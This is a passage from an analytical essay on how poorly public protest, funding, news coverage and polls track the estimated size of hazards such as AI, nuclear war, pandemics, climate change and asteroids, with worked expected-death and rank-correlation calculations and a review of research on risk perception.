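### Expected deaths by 2100

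A global catastrophe kills at least 10% of the population, which is now about 8.2 billion. Multiplying gives a minimum number of expected deaths:

minimum expected deaths = probability of catastrophe × 10% × 8.2 billion

For nuclear war, the expected death toll by 2100 is 4% × 820 million, or about 33 million. For AI, it is about 17 million using the superforecasters' figures and 98 million using the experts'. It is about 15 million for pandemics and 0.4 million for natural causes.

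These are minimums partly because the formula treats every catastrophe as if it killed exactly a tenth of humanity. Counting extinctions at their full toll changes the order. On the superforecasters' medians, AI has a 0.38% chance of killing nearly everyone and a further 1.75% chance of a lesser catastrophe:

0.38% × 8.2 billion + 1.75% × 820 million ≈ 45 million

The same calculation gives about 38 million for nuclear war, so AI is now slightly ahead of nuclear war rather than well behind it. Using the experts' figures, the total for AI is about 320 million.

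The figure of 0.4 million deaths from natural causes is probably too high for asteroids. Spread over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, it comes to more than 5,000 deaths a year, while the National Research Council estimated that asteroids would cause 91 a year. Some of the difference may come from supervolcanoes and other natural hazards, and some may arise because people find it hard to state very small probabilities.

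### A rank correlation, worked by hand

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table ranks the hazards by extinction risk, using Halstead's figure for climate change, and by largest protest. Pandemics rank above asteroids for protest because bereaved families have at least held demonstrations.

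| Hazard | Rank by extinction risk | Rank by protest | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pandemics | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Asteroids | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Climate change | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 22. With n hazards, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 22) / (5 × 24) = −0.10

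Mobilization and estimated magnitude show almost no relation across the five hazards, but climate change accounts for 16 of the 22 in the sum of squared rank differences, and its estimate is disputed. Ord's guess of 0.1% would move it from last place to second in magnitude, just above the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war, and raise the correlation to 0.70, which is fairly strong.

The measure of magnitude also matters. Ranked by estimated expected deaths per year, pandemics come first with at least 500,000 (from Madhav's simulations), followed by nuclear war with about 420,000, climate change with 250,000 (WHO's projection), AI with about 220,000 and asteroids with 91. The nuclear and AI figures are the superforecasters' minimums divided by 78 years. These estimates come from very different methods, so only their order is useful, and even that is doubtful in the middle of the ranking.

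| Measure of magnitude | Correlation with protest | With philanthropy | With the YouGov ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, with Halstead's climate figure | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Extinction risk, with Ord's climate figure | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

None of these results passes the usual test of statistical significance, which requires that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time. With only five hazards, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal can pass. Five hazards can be put in 120 different orders, so chance would produce one of those two 1.7% of the time. Swapping two neighboring hazards in a perfect match lowers the correlation to 0.90, and 10 of the 120 orders, or 8.3%, give a correlation at least that far from zero.

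The five hazards are also not a random sample. They are all well known, and a hazard that had attracted no attention would probably not be on the list.

### How the public ranks the threats

Polls can at least show whether the public's ranking of the hazards is stable. In September, YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) repeated the August question with another 1,101 Americans. Nuclear war came first again, at 51%, followed by climate change (35%), pandemics (26%), asteroids (25%) and AI (12%). The margin of error was almost four percentage points, so pandemics and asteroids were effectively tied.

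The national totals combine very different responses from the two parties. In August, 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Republicans ranked it last of the five hazards, which matches its rank by Halstead's estimate, though probably for different reasons.

The ranking of hazards depends on how the question is asked. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list three likely causes of extinction within 100 years, without suggesting any. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37%, cosmic events at 25% and AI at 9%. Had all kinds of war been grouped together, war would have come first at 75%. In an earlier YouGov poll that gave Britons a list to choose from, nuclear war led and about 17% picked AI. Some people may find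 extinction from AI plausible only once a pollster mentions it, or may worry that suggesting it sounds silly.

People rank the hazards differently when asked about concern rather than likelihood. In April 2023, more Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI causing extinction (46%) than about an asteroid causing it (37%), but they rated the asteroid as more likely to cause it. That same month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans to pick the most likely cause of extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war, 8% pandemics and 4% AI.

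Across all these polls, nuclear war ranks first or second of the five hazards and AI ranks fourth or fifth, whereas AI ranks first in the tournament's extinction estimates. The warnings of September 2026 may have moved AI up since these polls, because such rankings can change quickly after a major event. YouGov found that the share of Britons who named nuclear war rose from 43% to 61% in early 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, while every other threat stayed about where it was. The share who named AI was 5% in 2016 and had roughly tripled by 2023 (YouGov 2023). In both cases, public opinion moved in the direction the news justified.

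A high ranking still doesn't make a threat a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The title's "don't care" may be too harsh, since a voter could care a great deal about AI and still consider two other issues more pressing.

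### Research money and disease

Diseases provide a better test than catastrophes because there are many diseases and officials count the deaths from them. Most studies look at government research funding, which may respond to mobilization but is not itself mobilization.

In a 1999 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding for 29 conditions in 1996 with several measures of burden. They found no relation between funding and the number of people who had a disease, and a fairly weak correlation with deaths (0.40). Funding had a moderate to strong correlation (0.62) with disability-adjusted life-years, which count healthy years lost to illness and early death. That measure accounts for about 38% of the variation in funding (0.62 squared).

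Gillum and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2011 with funding data from 2006 and got 33%. In the meantime, the Institute of Medicine had advised the NIH to give more weight to disease burden, so the advice seems to have had little effect. AIDS received about $2.5 billion more than its American burden would predict, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease mostly caused by smoking, received about $600 million less. Using worldwide burden gave similar results, even though AIDS kills far more people abroad than in the United States. ACT UP and other activist groups probably explain part of the difference, since the lung disease never had a comparable movement.

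Attention tracks deaths less closely for the behaviors and exposures that cause disease. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) compared US deaths in 2017 from ten of them, including tobacco, diet, firearms and illicit drugs, with the attention each received from 2010 to 2019. The rank correlation with deaths was 0.16 for federal research funding, 0.27 for bills proposed in Congress and 0.19 for bills passed. For media mentions it was −0.02 in one database and 0.18 in another. With only ten causes, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so all of these results are compatible with no relation.

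Research funding per death varied widely by cause. Research on sexual behavior, a category that includes HIV, received $5.4 billion a year, or about $386,000 for each of the 14,000 deaths. Tobacco research received less than a tenth of that total for 440,000 deaths, or at most about $1,200 each. Firearm research received roughly $23 per death. It had been discouraged since 1996, when Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its injury-prevention money to promote gun control. The funding figures come from keyword searches, which may exaggerate the differences because a grant to study lung cancer might not include the word "tobacco".

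In a 2012 article in the *American Sociological Review*, Rachel Kahn Best studied what organized patients achieved for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. Each additional $1,000 of lobbying was associated with about $25,000 more in research funding the next year. The lobbying may not have caused all of that increase, since some groups may have lobbied hardest when more funding already looked likely. Best also argues that advocates changed how Congress compared diseases. They publicized the dollars spent per death, and funding began to follow deaths more closely. But patients whom people blamed for their illness, such as those with lung cancer, did badly under a system that rewarded sympathetic patients.

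Best's results suggest that mobilization affects funding, but whether mobilization follows magnitude is a separate question. If the deadliest diseases had the strongest lobbies, funding would match deaths better than it does. The dollars-per-death comparison shows that advocacy can improve the match, at least when campaigners for a deadly disease can point to a less deadly one that gets more money.

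### News coverage and causes of death

In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared coverage of 41 causes of death in two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. The newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases combined. According to the passage quoted in *Charting Death*, diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, but the 1,000 is probably a misprint for 100. The death rates in a companion study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), give a ratio of about 92 to 1.

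The pattern still held in 2023. In the Our World in Data analysis by Acisu and two co-authors, heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the American deaths studied that year but got 7% of the coverage in three news outlets, while homicide and terrorism got more than half. Terrorism's share of articles in *The New York Times* was over 18,000 times its share of deaths. Acisu reports in the methods note that a check against more than 200 US news sources gave similar results, so the choice of outlets doesn't explain the mismatch.

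Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, studied a much larger sample of about 823,000 US newspaper articles on 14 risks from 1999 to 2020. The university's Annenberg School for Communication reports that newspapers ran one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 for every death from terrorism, which is about 11,600 times as much coverage per death. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news*, by his research group, describes the same tendency to cover sensational risks over chronic illness.

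Some studies find that deadlier hazards get less coverage. Bomlitz and Brezis (2008), in *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media*, compared US news reports in 2003 with deaths from six health risks and found a correlation of −0.93. SARS and bioterrorism together killed fewer than a dozen Americans but generated over 100,000 reports, far more than smoking and physical inactivity, which killed almost 800,000. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bomlitz and Brezis deliberately compared new scares with familiar causes of death, and they acknowledge that their choice of risks may have biased the result. Including a rare, unreported disease among the six would have given a weaker correlation.

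By contrast, *Comparing frequency of online news coverage, worldwide mortality and perceived risk* reports that coverage by major online outlets rose with worldwide deaths. Because the study looked at specific diseases and injuries, it may have left out causes such as terrorism that produce the most extreme mismatches between coverage and deaths in other studies.

Coverage of a disease can rise and fall with its death toll even if differences in coverage between diseases don't match differences in deaths. *Death and the Media* (2024) compares weekly newspaper articles about typhoid with weekly deaths and cases in six American cities between 1890 and 1938. Coverage rose when typhoid did, but the same change in deaths led to a different change in coverage after cities cleaned up their water. In Isch's data, changes in death rates accounted for only a tiny fraction of changes in coverage. Most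 of the risks he studied probably changed too slowly to make news, whereas a typhoid outbreak could begin within a week.

Across causes of death, news coverage has little or no relation to the number of deaths, though over time it sometimes rises and falls with them. Readers may correct for some of this mismatch. Becker (2024) describes work by the psychologist Thorsten Pachur, who reexamined three studies and concluded that distorted reporting does not necessarily distort people's view of the risks.

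### Disaster relief during the Olympics

A severe disaster may attract both news coverage and relief money, so comparing deaths with coverage and relief can't show whether coverage affects relief. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg addressed this problem in a 2007 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They examined which of about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002 received US government relief. Some happened during the Olympics or when other big stories filled the evening news. The Olympics don't affect how deadly a disaster is, so if relief falls during the Games, reduced coverage is the likely reason.

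Relief was less likely during the Olympics, when a disaster had to kill about three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as on an ordinary day. Deadlier disasters were still more likely to get both coverage and relief, but the type and place of a disaster could outweigh a very large difference in deaths. To have the same chance of television coverage, a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano, and a disaster in Africa had to kill about 45 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe.

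Slow disasters do poorly by this measure, as one would expect if editors want pictures and a clear starting date. The results may apply less today, when people get news from many sources besides the evening broadcast. They also concern officials' decisions about emergency relief, and a movement that lasts for years may depend less on what else is in the news in a given week.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's two lists

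For a 1987 report called *Unfinished Business*, about 75 managers and specialists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked 31 environmental problems by four kinds of risk: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as property damage. They then compared their rankings with opinion polls.

The two lists had little in common. The public was most worried about hazardous waste sites, which the specialists rated as a medium or low risk. The specialists rated indoor radon and global warming as high risks, but neither worried the public much. The EPA's priorities were closer to the public's list than to its specialists', partly because Congress wrote the laws the agency had to enforce.

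This is imprecise evidence of little relation between expert and public rankings. The specialists often had poor data and relied on their judgment, and they did not combine the four kinds of risk into one ranking. Global warming has since moved from the bottom of the public's concerns to the top of many lists. A critic in 1987 could have complained that the public worried too little about the climate compared with specialists, while a critic in 2026 could use Halstead's estimates to argue that the public worries too much about climate change causing extinction.

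### The value of an extra dollar

These comparisons assume that larger hazards should get more effort. A common objection is that effort should instead depend on how much an extra dollar would achieve. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, from 80,000 Hours, gives neglectedness as one reason the organization's list of pressing problems differs from the public's ranking of threats.

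The two standards are closer than they seem. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a hazard removes the same share of the original danger. Then:

value of an extra dollar ∝ magnitude × tractability / current spending

Tractability here means how much of the danger a doubling of spending removes. Donors who follow this rule will keep moving money to the hazard where the next dollar has the highest value, until that value is the same for every hazard. Spending on each hazard is then proportional to its magnitude times its tractability. If the hazards are equally tractable, the best total for each is proportional to its magnitude, and a hazard that gets less than its share is the best place for the next dollar.

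Applying this to the table with the superforecasters' figures gives about 0.7 minimum expected deaths per dollar of yearly philanthropy for nuclear war, compared with 0.06 to 0.17 for AI. An extra dollar for preventing nuclear war would then be worth 4 to 12 times as much as one for AI safety. With the experts' estimate for AI, the two are about equal. Counting extinctions at their full toll would strengthen the case for AI safety, and including government spending could change the result in either direction. The assumption of equal tractability is probably the weakest part, since nobody knows how much doubling either budget would reduce the danger.

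According to Hadshar, the tournament's participants in 2022 divided three resources among the different risks, both before and after the tournament: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters gave the most of the $50 billion to nuclear war after the tournament.

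Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was underfunded at the time, which would explain why superforecasters gave it the largest share of an extra $10,000 despite their low estimates of the risk. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. The $10,000 was for avoiding "X-risk", or existential risk, and superforecasters rated AI as the largest extinction risk. They rated nuclear war as the largest catastrophic risk, which the $50 billion was meant to avoid, so they could have been following magnitude both times. The answers are now out of date, because MacArthur has since left the nuclear field and AI safety has attracted more donors.

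The objection is a reasonable defense of some apparent mismatches. The NIH has long argued that it must consider scientific opportunity as well as disease burden, so well-managed funding may correlate only moderately with burden. The objection is less convincing for news coverage, since editors probably don't consider whether murder is a neglected subject before running another story about a murder.

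Each additional protester may achieve more as a movement grows. A second march of 500 people may achieve as little as the first, while a movement of a million can change what a president says, as the Freeze apparently did in 1982. If so, someone with one free Saturday might do more good by joining a large movement than a neglected one, even if a donor with the same concerns should support the neglected one.

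## Do people misjudge the danger, or weigh other things?

Public effort can fail to track the size of a hazard for two reasons. People may misjudge the size, in which case better information should change what they fund and march for. Or they may have a fair idea of the size but also care about other things, such as whether the victims had any choice. Most psychologists who study risk have focused on the misjudgments. Friedman argues that Americans mostly know which dangers kill people and set their priorities by other standards.

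### Availability

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. This shortcut, the availability heuristic, usually works, because common things come to mind easily. It misleads people when something is memorable for another reason.

In the 1978 study of lethal events, participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that homicide was more common than suicide, according to Yudkowsky (2008). In fact, disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, and suicide was about twice as common as homicide.

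If people judge danger by availability, their concern about the five hazards should follow recent experience. It should jump during an outbreak or a heat wave and then fade, and people should ignore anything that has not happened in living memory. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) quotes the writer Bryan Walsh on asteroids and extinction-level disease: "These threats have no availability to us, so we treat them as unreal". The cycle of panic and neglect over pandemics fits this prediction, as does the jump in British fear of nuclear war when Russia invaded Ukraine.

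Asteroids fit this explanation less well. More Americans picked asteroids than AI in YouGov's 2025 extinction polls, although nobody has lived through a catastrophic impact. People may be drawing on images from films.

Living through a moderate disaster can also mislead people. Yudkowsky cites research on floodplains, where people who remember small floods tend to treat them as the worst that can happen. COVID-19 could have the same effect, since it fell far short of a global catastrophe and is now what most people picture when they hear "pandemic".

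### Dread and unfamiliarity

From the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly they were. His 1987 paper in *Science* covered 81 hazards and 18 qualities. Many of the qualities rose and fell together, so the researchers could summarize them as two. One was dread, which covered hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they hurt. The other was unfamiliarity, which covered hazards that seemed new, invisible, slow to do harm and poorly understood by scientists.

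The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they rated it and the more regulation they wanted. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely. In an earlier comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. The League members ranked X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked them seventh.

On this theory, nuclear war should worry people most, with pandemics close behind because germs are invisible and hard to control. Climate change should worry them somewhat less, since it arrives slowly and partly as familiar weather. AI should alarm people a lot because it is new and poorly understood. In 2017, Friedman asked Americans to compare risks two at a time and say which worried them more. Out of 100 risks, nuclear war ranked 7th, pandemics 23rd and climate change 46th, which fits the theory, but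 AI ranked 90th, just above asteroids at 95th. Few people in 2017 had used anything they thought of as advanced AI, so they may have found it too remote to dread.

Dread also can't explain changes over time. Nuclear weapons were presumably as dreadful in 2023 as at the height of the Freeze.

Sandman uses a similar list of qualities but calls the result "outrage". He compares a hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country with one that has a 1-in-10 chance of wiping out a neighborhood of 5,000 within a decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, but the second is far more upsetting. He also thinks people mostly consider a risk serious because it upsets them, and only sometimes the other way around. His example is Zika and dengue, which the same mosquitoes spread. Dengue does more harm, but the US government proposed spending far more on Zika after photographs of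 babies with undersized heads had circulated widely.

Sandman adds two exceptions that matter for global catastrophes. People may treat an extremely unlikely event as impossible, and they may deny a danger that is too frightening to think about. Both are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test. If alarm counts as evidence of dread and calm counts as evidence of too much dread, almost any poll result would fit the theory.

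### Scope neglect

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group heard that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

The usual explanation is that people picture a single bird with oil-soaked feathers and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. The number of birds hardly changes the picture. Yudkowsky cites a similar result in which residents of four western US states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one.

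Baum (2021), in *The Challenges of Addressing Rare Events And How to Overcome Them*, describes a survey in which Americans chose between a ground invasion of Iran that would kill 20,000 US troops and a nuclear attack that would kill Iranian civilians instead. Support for the nuclear attack was 55.6% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 47.7% when it would kill two million, so a twentyfold increase in deaths reduced support by only about eight percentage points. But respondents were also weighing American soldiers against foreign civilians, and some may have preferred the attack however many Iranians it killed.

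Scope neglect predicts that people will put little more effort into preventing a catastrophe that would kill a billion people than a disaster that would kill thousands. This would help explain why mobilization tracks magnitude so poorly across the five hazards. But it can't explain why protests against some hazards have been thousands of times larger than protests against others. It implies only that something other than size causes the differences.

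It also seems to conflict with Slovic's finding that catastrophic potential raises concern. Both could be true if, as Sandman suggests, people overreact to a possible pandemic that would kill millions but dismiss one that would kill billions because they have never seen or heard of anything so large.

### The social amplification of risk

Most people learn about hazards from others. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and their colleagues proposed that journalists, officials, scientists and campaigners can make a hazard seem more or less serious as they pass on information about it. The public's response can then cause further harm, such as lost sales or a stigma on a whole region.

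In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated, but more than 100,000 lined up for radiation checks, and buyers avoided farm products from the entire state. By contrast, radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, gets little attention even though it causes thousands of cancer deaths a year, perhaps because nobody is to blame for it and no single death makes the news.

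An event draws the widest reaction when people take it as a sign of worse to come. This fits PauseAI's sudden growth in September 2026, after three years of published warnings had produced much less growth. It also fits the case of the asteroid 2024 YR4, where officials played down the danger while the odds of impact were rising.

For climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, the theory predicts surges of attention after a summit, an invasion or an outbreak. It describes these surges well but would have been little help in forecasting them, because the relays can either amplify or dampen a risk and it is hard to tell beforehand which they will do.

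### Risks without precedent

Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that people neglect rare, extreme risks for reasons specific to those risks. The title adapts the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource such as a fishery each have a reason to overuse it. Communities often solve that problem because they can watch the fish disappear and learn to limit the catch, but nobody can learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that happens once.

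The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* summarizes law professor Wiener's lecture on the argument. He names three causes of neglect. The first is unavailability, described above. The second is mass numbing, in which people care less about each victim as the number of victims grows. The third is underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit may keep a company from poisoning a river, but it has less force against a disaster that would cost far more than the company owns, or would destroy the courts.

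His argument implies that people will mobilize more over climate change than over the other four hazards, because warming provides new evidence every year. That is roughly what has happened. It also implies that asteroids will be badly neglected, which is true of the public but not of governments.

Wiener also expects experts to be more worried than the public about such risks, the reverse of the pattern for nuclear power. That difference appears when people set priorities, but not when they estimate likelihood. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put it at 1%, and the experts at 6%. The public's figures are unreliable, since people's answers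 about tiny probabilities change so much with the wording, but they give no sign that the public is complacent about the likelihood of extinction.

### How bad would extinction be?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second would prevent all future generations from existing.

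Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this by asking 1,251 British and 855 American participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Different groups saw different versions of the question. The table covers participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, and shows the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%.

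| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the future. More participants considered the loss of the species when the victims were zebras, for whom they presumably felt less. When the scenario made people sterile instead of killing them, the change was not statistically significant among Americans.

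The standard answer, that the first step is worse, makes sense if only deaths count, because the first step kills four times as many people as the second. Whether people who give that answer are misjudging the danger depends on whether they would still give it after thinking about future generations. A one-paragraph reminder about future generations doubled the share who gave the other answer, so many people probably hadn't considered them. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still thought the first step was worse after reading the reminder.

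Coleman and colleagues studied whether such views affect priorities. 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority when they were asked about it on its own. Another group ranked it against seven other issues, and it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median participant said the chance of extinction would have to reach 30% before reducing it deserved to come first.

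The researchers then tried to lower that threshold by having half of 1,000 Americans first consider a risk to a city of one million people. This was meant to make them notice how much larger the stakes of extinction are. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half. However, the two groups gave almost the same answers when they divided limited resources between extinction risk and everyday problems.

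In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among untrained participants, but their priorities were no different. Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed. The experiments tested brief exercises on online volunteers, so they don't show what years of news or campaigning could do. But they make it less likely that people calculate their priorities and get one number wrong.

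### A hundred risks, compared in pairs

Friedman's survey is the most thorough test of the idea that people misjudge danger. He surveyed 3,000 Americans online in June and July 2017. His list of 100 risks included all 69 that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, along with threats such as war, terrorism and asteroid impact.

Each respondent saw 60 random pairs of risks and chose one from each pair. Depending on the question, they chose the risk they thought had killed more Americans in the past year, was more unfair to its victims, or was more the federal government's responsibility to reduce. The most important question asked which risk the government should spend more money on. A risk's score on each question is the share of its pairs in which respondents chose it, from 0 to 1. Choosing between two risks forces people to make trade-offs, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything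 a top priority.

Friedman reports that respondents knew fairly well which risks kill the most people. Perceived and actual mortality had a correlation of 0.82, and people picked the deadlier of two risks 72% of the time. Republicans and Democrats were about equally accurate. Heavy news coverage didn't seem to reduce accuracy, which was also 72% for the tenth of risks with the most press mentions, although it was only 65% for terrorism.

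He then estimated how well the other scores predicted priority for spending:

priority = 0.11 × harm + 0.41 × unfairness + 0.34 × responsibility + 0.18 × expected growth + 0.21 × worry − 0.10 × disaster potential + adjustments for the type of risk

If one risk scored 0.10 higher than another on unfairness and the same on everything else, its priority score would be about 0.04 higher. The same gap in perceived harm would add only 0.01, which could be due to chance. In the clearest example, respondents ranked terrorism 51st for deaths, close to bicycle accidents, but second for both unfairness and government responsibility, and third for spending.

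The table gives the ranks of the five hazards among the 100 risks.

| Hazard | Spending priority | Harm last year | Unfairness | Government responsibility | Disaster potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 21 | 96 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 88 | 15 | 19 | 22 |
| Climate change | 38 | 79 | 78 | 28 | 61 |
| AI | 88 | 95 | 93 | 69 | 97 |
| Asteroids | 97 | 100 | 94 | 83 | 85 |

Ranking the five hazards by unfairness or by responsibility gives the same order as ranking them by spending priority. Democrats ranked climate change 6th for priority and Republicans ranked it 69th, a difference the national figure doesn't show. The rank for AI dates from more than five years before ChatGPT, and recent polls suggest it would be higher now.

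Friedman also estimated a simpler equation using only harm, unfairness and responsibility. For nuclear war, which scored 0.15, 0.70 and 0.86 on them, it gives:

0.287 × 0.15 + 0.479 × 0.70 + 0.370 × 0.86 − 0.066 ≈ 0.63

The actual priority score was 0.66, whereas an equation using harm alone would have given 0.32. Making the same comparison for the other hazards shows where the explanation works.

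| Hazard | Predicted from harm alone | Predicted from all three | Actual priority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Pandemics | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Climate change | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| AI | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Asteroids | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The three scores predict priority closely for every hazard except climate change. Respondents ranked climate change 11th among the risks most likely to get worse, which probably explains why they wanted to spend more on it than its other scores would suggest. The close fit slightly overstates how well the scores predict priority, because Friedman estimated the equation from the same survey.

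### How far the survey settles the question

The largest limitation is that Friedman asked about harm and deaths in the past year. No American had died in a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or an AI takeover, so anyone who knew that could rank those risks correctly without knowing how likely they were. This is why respondents were unusually accurate about existential risks. The 0.82 correlation shows that people know cancer does more harm than tornadoes, but it is weak evidence of whether they misjudge rare catastrophes. GovAI's *Appendix B* reproduces a survey of Americans with more suitable wording. Its questions were about events that could seriously affect at least 10% of the world's population.

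Friedman's question about disaster potential comes closer to testing whether people misjudge the danger. He asked respondents which risk could do more harm to Americans in a particularly disastrous year. They put heart disease first, contaminated drinking water second and cancer third. They ranked drowning 74th, ahead of asteroids and AI. Taken literally, these answers are badly wrong, since heart disease kills a similar number of people every year and a large asteroid could kill nearly everyone. Respondents may have allowed for how unlikely the disastrous year was, but we would also expect these answers from people who can't easily imagine something that has never happened. On this point the survey gives Wiener some support.

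The effect of harm is weak partly because the equation also includes worry and disaster potential, which overlap with harm. In the simpler equation without them, harm's coefficient is 0.29, more than twice as large, and very unlikely to be due to chance. Unfairness and responsibility still matter more than harm in that equation.

The evidence is also correlational, as Friedman says. People might decide that they want more money spent on terrorism and then rate terrorism as unfair to justify that view. He points out that if they had adjusted their beliefs about deaths in the same way, those beliefs would have been less accurate. That is a good reason to trust the harm scores, but it doesn't apply to the scores for unfairness and responsibility, which have no correct answers to check them against.

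News coverage may affect those judgments even if it doesn't distort beliefs about deaths. Across the 100 risks, spending priority correlated at 0.55 with press mentions but only 0.31 with actual deaths. Friedman thinks the news probably influences what people consider unfair or the government's job. If so, social amplification may still operate through people's values.

His follow-up survey of 500 people suggests that the rival explanations overlap. Respondents chose the main reason for their answers from a list. For unfairness, the most common was that victims can't control their exposure (21%), and extreme pain and suffering was also common (15%). Slovic would count both under dread. For government responsibility, the most common was that the risk affects many people (22%). Magnitude may therefore influence priorities after all, by affecting what people think the government owes them.

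### Should experts correct the public?

The judge Richard Posner and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein both think the public handles risk badly, but they emphasize opposite errors. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner argues that people pay too little attention to the consequences of unlikely disasters. Sunstein emphasizes probability neglect, in which people think about how terrible an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. Both want governments to rely more on cost-benefit analysis and would let experts spend money where it saves the most lives, even if voters would rather spend it elsewhere.

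Slovic has documented many of the public's mistakes, but he argues that ordinary people mean something broader by "risk" than expected deaths. He also argues that their concerns about consent, fairness and future generations are legitimate, even though experts' calculations usually omit them. In 2006 he, Dan Kahan and two other scholars criticized Sunstein for treating disagreements about values as errors of fact.

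Friedman agrees that values matter, and says that reasonable people can disagree about which victims most deserve protection. He argues that telling voters that terrorism kills few people is pointless because they already know. He leaves open how much weight governments should give these judgments, but suggests it could depend on how stable and consistent they are. In Schubert's experiments, a short reminder changed many people's view of extinction, which is a reason for caution about relying on such judgments.

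His defense of the public is strongest for familiar dangers. A voter who understands the death tolls and still prefers counterterrorism to motorcycle safety hasn't made a mistake that an expert could correct. For asteroids, engineered pandemics and advanced AI, most voters lack comparable knowledge, and specialists can reasonably tell them how likely a disaster is or what would reduce the risk. Wiener thinks the best case for precaution is that people can't learn from a catastrophe after it happens. He also warns that precautions carry their own risks. A country that kept nuclear weapons to deflect asteroids, for example, would probably be accepting a larger danger to reduce a smaller one.

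But experts have values too. Schubert and colleagues gave their standard question to a small group of people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 86% thought the step from 80% to 100% was the worse one, compared with 23% of the British public. When such people say that the public neglects extinction, they may be correcting a mistake about probability, but they are also asking the public to care more about people who don't exist yet.

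## Why shared danger does not by itself produce a movement

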